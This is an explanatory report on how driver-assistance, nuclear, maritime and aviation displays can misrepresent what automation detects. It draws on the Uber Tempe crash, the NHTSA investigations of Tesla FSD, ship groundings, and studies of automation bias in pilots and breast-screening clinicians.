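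This conclusion depends on how visible Herzberg was. According to the preliminary report, the street lights did not directly light the place where she crossed. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found the lighting sufficient and the road considerably easier to see than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same SUV at 8 km/h (5 mph) could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, standing with a bicycle near the median, from 194 metres away. The officer was driving slowly and taking part in a test of whether a pedestrian was visible, so that distance overstates how far away an unprepared driver would notice someone. But Herzberg was less than half the test distance away when the SUV left the curve.

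The view of the road could have warned an operator earlier than a preview would have. According to the braking calculation, the last chance to stop short of Herzberg came about two seconds before impact. At that moment the reconstructed preview shows a bicycle riding up the next lane, clear of the green ribbon. The preview would not have shown a conflict for another 0.8 seconds, and a reviewer relying on it would then have needed time to react. An operator looking through the windscreen could have seen Herzberg moving towards the SUV's lane without having to decide whether she was a pedestrian or a cyclist.

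The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, a decline in monitoring that often follows when a system seldom fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

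Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the operator's failure as the probable cause, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips around the same route and that it makes little sense to treat Uber's role as merely contributing. The objection has force because Uber relied on its operators as the main safeguard against known weaknesses in its software but rarely checked whether they were watching. But it doesn't change the finding about what was visible from the driver's seat, and Uber's failings didn't remove the operator's own duty to watch. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

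Uber's test vehicles originally carried two people, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The person in the driver's seat would ideally call out what was ahead, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, and the other would check on a laptop whether the system had detected it. This is a good way to find missed hazards because it starts from the road rather than the list of detected objects. It might not have exposed the error in Tempe, since the system had detected Herzberg and the second person might have simply confirmed that. But the person in the driver's seat would have had to be looking at her to call her out.

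Uber moved to one operator per vehicle in the autumn of 2017, after the tablet had made it easier to tag events. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each vehicle again. The person in the passenger seat handled the tablet, leaving the one in the driver's seat free to watch the road.

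## Driver-assistance displays and hazards that never appear on screen

The operator in Tempe had no display showing what her car's software had detected, but many newer cars have one. This section uses Tesla's as the main example because the company publishes its manuals and US regulators have investigated the driving system behind the display, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches and takes over when necessary. NHTSA, the US agency that regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, estimates that about 3.2 million cars have it.

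According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S manual, the software uses camera images to build a model of the area around the car. The screen shows the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. It also previews part of the plan by highlighting the objects the car is responding to, showing blue arrows in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead, and displaying a message for upcoming lane changes on highways.

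### How detections become pictures

A detector's score threshold forces a trade-off between missing real objects and showing phantoms, objects that aren't there. Suppose a ladder lying in the road scores above 0.5 in 60% of camera frames and above 0.2 in 90%. Suppose also that shadows and patches of tar, which can look like debris, score above 0.5 in 0.1% of frames and above 0.2 in 2%. At ten frames a second, a threshold of 0.5 puts a phantom on the screen about once every 100 seconds, and a threshold of 0.2 does so about every five seconds. A designer who wants fewer phantoms will choose the higher threshold and miss the ladder in 40% of frames instead of 10%. Averaging over several frames makes the trade-off less severe but delays the appearance of real objects.

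An object that passes the threshold appears on screen only if the display has a figure for it. Tesla has added figures over the years. *Instrument Panel*, in Tesla's 2021 Model X manual, describes an optional setting that added details such as stop lights, trash cans and poles. A driver who left it off would presumably have seen no poles on the screen, even if the car had detected them.

Later software also draws objects that it can't identify. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide from the independent website Not Tesla App, dates this to FSD Beta 10.69.2. The screen shows any such object as a pile of debris, so a ladder and a kitchen chair would look the same, but the driver would at least know that something was there and where to look.

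The display can also leave out a hazard attached to an object it does show. In the US edition of its limitations page, Tesla warns owners about "rare objects" such as ramps, cargo and open doors that stick out from vehicles. If the software recognises a parked lorry but not the ramp behind it, a standard drawing of a lorry would leave the ramp out. The missing ramp may be harder to notice than a missing lorry, because the driver sees an object on the screen in roughly the right place.

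Tesla warns that its cameras may miss objects because of an obstructed view or the cameras' angle or coverage, but the manual describes no symbol for road the cameras can't see. If the screen draws the lane behind a parked van in the same grey as the lane in front of it, the driver can't tell which part the cameras can see. A display could use a grid like Autoware's to shade the hidden areas.

Tesla tells owners that the on-screen picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what FSD takes into account, and that FSD uses camera data that may not appear there. Tessie's *UI_a114_drivingVisualizationDegraded* describes an alert for a fault in the connection between the driving computer and the screen that may keep lane lines and other vehicles off the display.

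Waymo's passenger screen also simplifies what the sensors detect, but the rider of a driverless taxi doesn't have to prevent a crash, so a missing object mostly affects the rider's trust. A Tesla driver is responsible for the car at all times, and the same omission could affect whether they brake.

### What Tesla tells owners about relying on the picture

The note about the "holistic representation" covers only cases in which the car has more information than it displays. An owner who read only that note might conclude that the car always has at least as much information as the screen suggests. Separately, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system "may not always detect or appropriately react to pedestrians, cyclists and other road users". It gives a similar warning about animals and adds that low light, direct sun, rain, snow and fog can significantly degrade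 performance.

Tesla also tells drivers never to assume they can predict where the car will stop or continue through an intersection. This advice is sensible, but it limits the usefulness of a plan preview, since the main reason to show someone a plan is to let them predict what will happen. Drivers who follow the manual will treat the picture as extra information and keep watching the road.

Tesla has been less cautious in its advertising. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, NHTSA listed fifteen public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these posts would have little reason to look for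 hazards missing from the screen in bad weather.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

A car can warn its driver about poor visibility without detecting the hazard behind it. Fog may hide a stopped car completely, but the camera image will still look pale and blurred, and software can learn to recognise that. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Because FSD relies only on cameras, the company introduced a degradation detection system for this purpose with a software update.

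An alert about poor visibility gives the driver reason to rely less on a screen that shows no hazards, as in the earlier example with glare. NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's alerts work. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* has several versions, one for each stage of the investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A fatal crash occurs with FSD in use |
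| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031 |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a detailed request for information |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for Tesla's answers on the crashes |

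NHTSA also narrowed the defect it suspected. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the suspected defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it was a failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Glare or something in the air, such as fog or dust, had impaired the cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to recognise these common conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

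Tesla's answers then revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with late or absent warnings. In each of the additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be others, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search.

The timing of an alert matters as much as whether it appears. Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and that its driver takes two seconds to start braking at 7 m/s². The distance needed to stop is:

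d = 30 × 2 + 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 124 m

The car covers that distance in just over four seconds, so an alert one second before impact comes about three seconds too late. NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how soon after that it disengages. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

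Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a modest estimate, especially from the manufacturer, and "affected" may mean only an earlier alert. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and said it would examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

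In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it. If the method works as described, it would recover information at the sensor, which is more useful than a warning that the information is missing. It would help less in dense fog, where little light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera.

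The design of the alert may have mattered too. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked what testing had led to the change. A driver who is looking at the road can hear a chime but may not notice a silent yellow message, so the change probably made the alert less useful to drivers who were supervising most carefully.

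These documents concern detection and warnings, and NHTSA's summaries don't describe what was on the screen in any of the crashes. If FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, it had nothing to draw there, and the screen probably showed an open lane. If it lost track of the vehicle, the vehicle's image probably appeared and then vanished. Both are inferences, since Tesla's display doesn't match its detections exactly. NHTSA wrote that the drivers "may have been unaware" that their cars had encountered conditions that impaired FSD, and it asked Tesla to recreate what each screen would have displayed just before and during the crash. If the agency publishes those recreations, they could establish what the screens showed.

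The crashes also can't provide a miss rate. NHTSA selected them because they happened in poor visibility, so they exclude every occasion when FSD missed a vehicle and the driver braked in time. The agency has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would help it estimate how often such crashes happen, but not how often the screen omits a hazard.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those for crash data and screen recreations. Transport Topics reported in March that the upgrade to an engineering analysis could eventually lead NHTSA to seek a recall. The analysis appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

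Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes listed in federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. The filings list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged, but that alone doesn't connect the crashes to poor visibility or to anything on a screen.

### Traffic lights in the wrong state

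A separate NHTSA investigation deals more directly with what the screen shows. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 18 complaints and one media report about cars at red lights. The complainants alleged that the car failed to stop fully, failed to stay stopped, or failed to "accurately detect and display the correct traffic signal state". The agency doesn't say how many made the last allegation, which it had not confirmed. It also found six crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an intersection against a red light, four of which caused injuries.

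A wrong light on the screen could have two causes. The software may have classified a red light as green, in which case the screen accurately showed the software's mistake. Or the software may have been right and the screen drew the light wrongly. The two faults look identical to the driver but need different repairs.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) would allow investigators to tell them apart. The agency asked Tesla for recordings of the centre display and for a timeline of each incident, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must list separately what the system perceived, what it indicated to the driver, what it planned to do, and how it indicated that plan. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what the system indicated and what it planned to do. If a car displayed a red light while planning to drive through it, for example, the driver would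 have had good reason to expect it to stop. In February 2026, Tesla received more time for some of its answers.

Software can also recognise an object correctly but get its role wrong. The AI Incident Database includes a 2021 case in which a Tesla Model 3 on a highway seemed to detect an endless trail of traffic lights. The car was following a truck that was carrying traffic lights, none of which controlled the road. The driver could easily catch this error by looking at the truck ahead.

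### Poles, chains and gates

Thin obstacles are difficult even for vehicles with lidar and radar. In June 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 672 driverless taxis after an empty one hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. The company told NHTSA that its software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of the harm a collision would do, and that the map had no hard edge between the pole and the road. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because vehicles running earlier versions could hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

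The two recalls probably involve different kinds of error. The system had the pole in its world model but gave it the wrong importance, so a screen could have shown the planned path running straight into it, and a passenger might have noticed. A chain can go undetected because so little of it is visible.

If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, each pixel near the centre of the image covers roughly 3.4 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. A chain one centimetre thick fills less than a third of a pixel at that distance, and doesn't fill a whole one until it is about 15 metres away. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even if it starts braking instantly. A long chain slightly changes a whole row of pixels, so a good network might detect it earlier, but the signal is weak and easily confused with a crack or a shadow.

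### Detecting obstacles without naming them

An occupancy representation reduces the need to recognise objects. It divides the space around the vehicle into small cells, and a network estimates the probability that each cell contains something solid. The vehicle can then avoid the occupied cells without identifying what is in them. Tesla presented a camera-based network of this kind in 2022. The shuttle in the earlier example would no longer need a separate class for the kitchen chair, because the chair's seat and legs would occupy a few cells in the lane.

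This is an advance over a fixed list of classes, and it could also improve the preview if the display draws the occupied cells. A ramp behind a lorry could then appear as a rough block, even if the software has no figure for a ramp. If the display draws only named objects, the vehicle may steer around a hazard that the driver never sees on the screen.

Small cells are expensive. A grid 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high, made of cubes 0.4 metres on each side, has:

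200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 cells

Halving the sides of the cubes multiplies their number by eight, to about 5.1 million. The one-centimetre chain takes up about 0.05% of the volume of each 0.4-metre cube it crosses. The network can still mark the cube as occupied if such cubes were marked as occupied in its training examples. But developers often make those examples from lidar scans, and a chain that returned few laser points may appear in them as free space.

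Steam, a plastic bag and a concrete block can all appear to fill a cell, so the software still has to judge which obstacles matter, as Waymo's did with its damage score. It can get that judgement wrong even when it detects the obstacle correctly.

Occupancy alone also doesn't predict where an object will go. Some networks estimate a velocity for each cell, which would have helped with a pedestrian like the one in Tempe. But the velocity of a child standing on the kerb gives little warning that the child is about to run.

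Other hazards occupy no space above the road. Black ice is almost flat, a pothole lies below the surface, and a red light is a hazard because it means the car must stop. An occupancy network might correctly mark the lane as free in all three cases. The network also receives the same images as the object detector, so when glare hides a stopped car from the cameras, it can only estimate whether that space is occupied. If the display draws that estimate as free space, the driver will see an open lane.

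## Displays that report what the automation believes

Displays misled operators in this way long before cars used neural networks. Panels in control rooms, ships' bridges and cockpits show three kinds of state. A measured state comes from a sensor on the thing itself, such as a switch that trips when a valve closes. An inferred state comes from a calculation, such as a ship's position worked out from its speed and heading. A commanded state is only an instruction the system sent, such as "close the valve". All three can look the same on a panel, and official inquiries describe crews who mistook one for another.

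### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. When the pressure fell, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

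A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent. It did not show the valve's position, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

Emergency pumps started automatically and sent in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was high, so the operators feared that the system was filling up completely and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the reactor was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. If the operators had left the pumps running at full flow, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

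Other instruments contradicted the light. Pressure had fallen while the level in the pressurizer rose. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had seen the same combination in 1977, when a relief valve of the same kind stuck open. The pipe downstream of the valve at Three Mile Island was also unusually hot, but the operators attributed the heat to a leak in the valve that predated the accident. The level reading was a real measurement, but it also misled them because they inferred from a full pressurizer that the whole system was full.

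### The estimated position of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, updating the last known position from the ship's compass and speed log. The receiver's calculation did not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest.

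NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why nobody on the bridge noticed the change. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the makers of the autopilot had not programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank or frozen positions. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the console looked the same as before.

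For more than a day, that map showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track. The officers concluded that they were on course. They ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where they thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Spread over 33.5 hours, the error had grown by only half a nautical mile an hour:

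17 / 33.5 ≈ 0.5 knots

The officers had evidence from outside the GPS receiver. A second receiver, which used land-based Loran-C radio stations, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe because, at the average rate of drift, the gap would already have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not making deliberate comparisons. The depth sounder could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left its alarm at the harbour setting of zero.

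The lookouts saw a yellow light, then red lights on the radio towers of Nantucket, which ships in the proper lane don't usually see. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. He also failed to find a buoy that the ship should have passed, but told the master that he had seen it, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and inferred from the display that the buoy must be there.

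### A false picture of the ground

A measured state can also be wrong, so better sensors don't remove the problem. ATSB's *Synthetic vision display error involving Pilatus PC-12, VH-OWA* (2017), an Australian inquiry, describes a medical flight that took off from a remote airport in Western Australia at about 1:45 a.m. on 18 June 2016. Each of the two pilots' main screens showed a synthetic vision picture of the runway and terrain behind the usual flight information.

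Eighteen seconds after take-off, at about 250 feet, the reading on the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, fell to zero. Both of its antennas had failed, and the altimeter sent the wrong height to the synthetic vision system marked as valid. On both screens, the runway slid off to the left and the ground seemed to rush up towards the aircraft, but no warning appeared.

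The pilot flying pulled back on the controls. The aircraft had already been climbing, so the manoeuvre was unnecessary, and it reduced the airspeed near the ground to 101 knots, against a target of 110. The second pilot looked outside, saw the horizon by moonlight and warned that the nose was too high. The pilot flying then turned to a small standby instrument and lowered the nose. The picture corrected itself at about 850 feet.

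The two pilots had more than 26,000 flying hours between them, and both had coped with failed instruments at night and at low level. They also knew that synthetic vision was not meant for primary navigation. They told the ATSB that the picture was so prominent that it was hard to ignore, and that they could not pick out the correct attitude symbols drawn on top of it. Switching the picture off meant pressing two buttons or using a cursor, while the pilot flying needed both hands for the aircraft.

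The second pilot caught the false picture by looking outside, but that would not have helped on a moonless night or in cloud. Honeywell, which made the system, later advised pilots to follow the primary flight information on the same screen. The pilot flying thought Honeywell should have directed them to the standby instrument instead. That seems better, since it moves the pilot's eyes away from the false picture.

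### False satellite signals in the Red Sea

A working receiver can also report a wrong position if someone interferes with the signals. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing supplies counterfeit ones from which the receiver calculates a false position. Jamming tends to leave a gap that equipment can detect. Under spoofing, alarms may stay silent and the bridge may look normal, according to *GNSS disruption at sea*, guidance from the marine insurer UK P&I Club.

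On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah. Ships broadcast their identity and position over a radio system called AIS. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) reports that the *Antonia*'s broadcast position had made large jumps before the grounding and at one point was about 80 km inland. The tracking company Pole Star Global found evidence that counterfeit signals had put false positions into the ship's navigation system, though the shipping company had not publicly confirmed the cause (Inside GNSS, *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*). gCaptain noted that several other vessels in the Red Sea had reported interference lasting for hours the day before the grounding.

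This evidence comes from outside the ship, so it is weaker than the evidence about the *Royal Majesty*. The AIS transmitter and the chart display don't necessarily use the same receiver, so the broadcast track is only a good clue to what the officers saw. A jump of 80 km onto dry land should also be obvious on a chart, while a false signal that shifted the ship's reported position a little at a time would be much harder to notice.

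### Why everything on the screen agrees

People often judge a display by whether its parts fit together. On the *Royal Majesty* they fitted perfectly. Let s be the ship's true position, ŝ the system's estimate, and e the error:

e = s − ŝ

If the chart places a shoal at m, the display draws it at m − ŝ from the ship, but the real shoal is at

m − s = (m − ŝ) − e

A forecast has the same error, e. For a ship moving at velocity v, the display predicts a position of ŝ + vt after time t, while the true position will be s + vt. Even if the display predicts the ship's movement correctly, the distance it shows to every rock on the chart can still be wrong by e.

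Comparing the ship's symbol with the planned track didn't reveal the error e either. The autopilot steered to keep the estimated position on the track, so the symbol would have stayed on the line however far the ship drifted. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. When the master compared the chart with the screen, they matched because both positions came from that receiver.

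The autopilot had an automatic check, which failed for the same reason. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. While the satellite signal lasted, the alarm compared an estimate with a measurement. Once the cable had come loose, both devices started from nearly the same point and used the same compass and speed log. If d is the distance and direction calculated from those two instruments, the comparison became:

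(ŝ₀ + d) − (ŝ₀ + d) = 0

Neither term included the drift. Earlier GPS faults had made the map jump and had usually set off this alarm, so a steady map and no alarm probably reassured the officers.

Radar is different because it measures m − s directly. If the display draws radar echoes over the charted objects, each echo appears at a distance e from its object's symbol. If the second officer had set the radar's range to twelve miles instead of six, it would have shown him Nantucket where the map showed open sea.

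Even this check can fail by coincidence. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw an echo exactly where the display had drawn the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. NTSB thinks that it was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck. If a is the position of the wreck buoy and b that of the entrance buoy, the echo falls on the wrong symbol when

a − s = b − ŝ, or a − b = e

The wreck buoy lies 15 miles west-southwest of the entrance buoy. By 18:45 the ship had been drifting west-southwest at half a knot for about 30 hours, a distance of about 15 miles. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing the buoy, and he didn't think he needed to see it.

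Extra instruments help only if they get their data from separate sources. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship with three GPS units, one of which began to give wrong positions. The chart display, the radars and the AIS all showed the same wrong position. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef before the pilot noticed that a navigation light on the reef was showing red. Satellite interference can also affect instruments that an officer might well use to check the GPS. In a survey described in Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*, respondents listed the gyrocompass and the Doppler speed log among the affected systems.

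### Showing the source and age of each value

A display can be less misleading if it shows where each value came from, when the system last measured it, and whether it was commanded, inferred or measured. The labels below are examples.

| What the operators took from the display | Kind of value | A more informative label |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve is closed | Commanded | Close signal sent; position not measured |
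| The *Royal Majesty* is on its track | Inferred | Estimated from compass and speed log; last satellite position 33 hours ago |
| The aircraft is about to hit the ground | Measured, but wrong | Radio altimeter, current |
| A ship is where its spoofed receiver places it | Measured from false signals | GPS, current |

The first two labels would have given the operators a good reason to check. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the valve would have been better still. For a ship's position, the age of the last measurement matters because the error grows with it. If the last measurement was accurate to within r₀ and the current could carry the ship at up to c, then after time t the ship may be anywhere within a radius of

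r = r₀ + ct

The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS was accurate to about 100 metres. A display that allowed for a one-knot current could have drawn a circle of possible positions that grew to a radius of about 33 nautical miles by the time of the grounding, wide enough to cover the shoal.

The NTSB recommended similar changes, including a standard way for receivers to indicate that they were using dead reckoning, and alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also wanted ships' systems to compare several independent receivers and alert the crew when their readings differ, which goes beyond labelling.

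Labels also let people use estimates safely. In its guidance on satellite interference, Admiralty (2025) advises navigators to switch to dead reckoning when they have no other reliable position, and to make sure that crews understand what the display shows in that mode. Dead reckoning misled the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, but it is a sensible fallback for a crew who know they are using it.

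### When the label is there and the crew still trusts the picture

The ferry *Marco Polo* had labels of this kind. At 02:00 on 22 October 2023, while the ferry was on its way to Karlshamn in Sweden, a software fault reset the date on one of its two GPS receivers to March 2004. The chart display and the radars rejected that receiver's signal and raised alarms. The crew acknowledged the alarms but took no further action, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025). The chart display had switched to dead reckoning, and after the acknowledgement only a small marking in a side panel showed this. One radar displayed the position in red, with the words "Dead Reckoned" underneath.

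The chart display showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard, when it was really drifting two or three degrees to port. At 17 knots, an error of five degrees in direction adds up to about three nautical miles in two hours:

17 × 2 × sin 5° ≈ 3

The ferry was supposed to pass east of the island of Hanö but passed west of it, and at 05:13 it struck a shoal. The hull shook for about 20 seconds and the speed fell from 17 knots to 9. The master came to the bridge, checked the chart display, which showed the ship on its planned route, and continued towards the port. Eleven minutes later, the ship ran aground again and stopped. The display now showed it drifting slowly in water 30 metres deep, so the master concluded that it had lost propulsion.

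An hour after that, he telephoned the rescue centre. The ship's other GPS receiver was working and fed the AIS transmitter, so the operator on shore could see the correct track. The operator told him the ship appeared to be on a shoal, but the master replied that his chart display showed 30 metres of water. He did not accept that the display was wrong until after a second call, in which the rescue centre asked him to check the position on a paper chart.

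The small marking was a weak design, and a larger one might have worked better. But the master kept believing the chart after two violent impacts, a reported oil leak and a direct warning from someone with better data, which suggests that a chart can be so persuasive that even a clear label might not make people doubt it. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority also found gaps in the crew's training and procedures. For example, nobody had turned on the echo sounder before the second grounding.

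Labels are least useful when the measurement is wrong. In the Australian aircraft, "radio altimeter, current" would have been an accurate label for a wrong height, and it might have made the pilots trust the display more. A spoofed position would also be labeled with a recent time and a reliable source. Catching such errors requires comparing the measurement with something that doesn't share the fault, such as the moonlit horizon or the light on the reef.

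Labels also cannot reveal a hazard the system missed, such as the shuttle's kitchen chair, because the world model contains no value for them to describe.

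## How people read an empty display

An attendant whose screen omits the kitchen chair has to look at the road to find it. Psychologists have tested whether people look in such situations, mostly with aids that give an alert when they detect a problem. When such an aid misses a problem, its user, like the attendant, gets no signal from the machine but has good evidence close by.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for information and weighing it. It can cause omission errors, such as never looking up from an empty screen, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite evidence against it. An attendant who swerved to avoid a phantom motorcycle on the screen would be making a commission error.

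### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss events without aids, so a miss alone doesn't show that an aid caused it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that directly tested whether an aid causes misses. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map.

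Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events in a session, and for those six, both groups had the same instruments and no alert.

The students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events, and those with it missed 2.44. But students with the aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events that it announced correctly, compared with 72 for the others. They also did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. Someone who looked only at the total would recommend the aid and overlook the events on which it did harm.

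On average, these students believed that the aid announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Although they watched the instruments less, their tracking was not significantly better than the other group's, and they reported just as much effort. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events.

On six further events the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average.

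Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of modern airliners simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, much as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* reported a buoy he had not seen. A reviewer's account of what they checked is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

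### Training and a second crew member

Skitka's group then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's messages and others that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every message.

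The training about errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the ordinary instructions. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

The difference makes sense, because a wrong message shows the student when and where to check. An event that the aid misses produces no message, so an instruction to verify messages doesn't help. To catch it, the student has to keep scanning the instruments throughout the session, which is much harder to sustain. Phantoms and missed hazards in a plan preview differ in the same way.

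The failure of the second person is more surprising. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss only about 10%:

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

That would be about 0.6 of the six events. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in their study that pairs and people working alone were equally likely to miss events. Both students could see the gauges, so either could have noticed the event, whereas the two shuttle attendants had only the preview. The multiplication problems may have taken up the second student's attention, and a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more.

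### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Breast screening provides evidence from professionals doing their normal work. Clinicians examine breast X-rays (mammograms) and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas that might be cancerous so that the clinician doesn't overlook them. An image that CAD leaves unmarked resembles a plan preview that shows no obstacles.

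Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 clinicians the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers chose cases so that CAD missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and putting marks only in the wrong places on the other eleven. The clinicians did so badly that the researchers asked another 19 to examine the same images without CAD, to find out whether the cases were simply difficult.

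| CAD's output for the cancer | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 21% | 46% |

The difficulty of the cases doesn't account for the gap. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, clinicians recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

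The researchers could not assign clinicians to the two groups at random. The group without CAD had fewer radiologists, which should have put it at a disadvantage if it mattered. But the group with CAD also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so some of its members may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

A newer experiment compares the same people with and without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten clinicians from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The clinicians examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The median clinician recalled 71% of those 14 without AI but only 39% with it.

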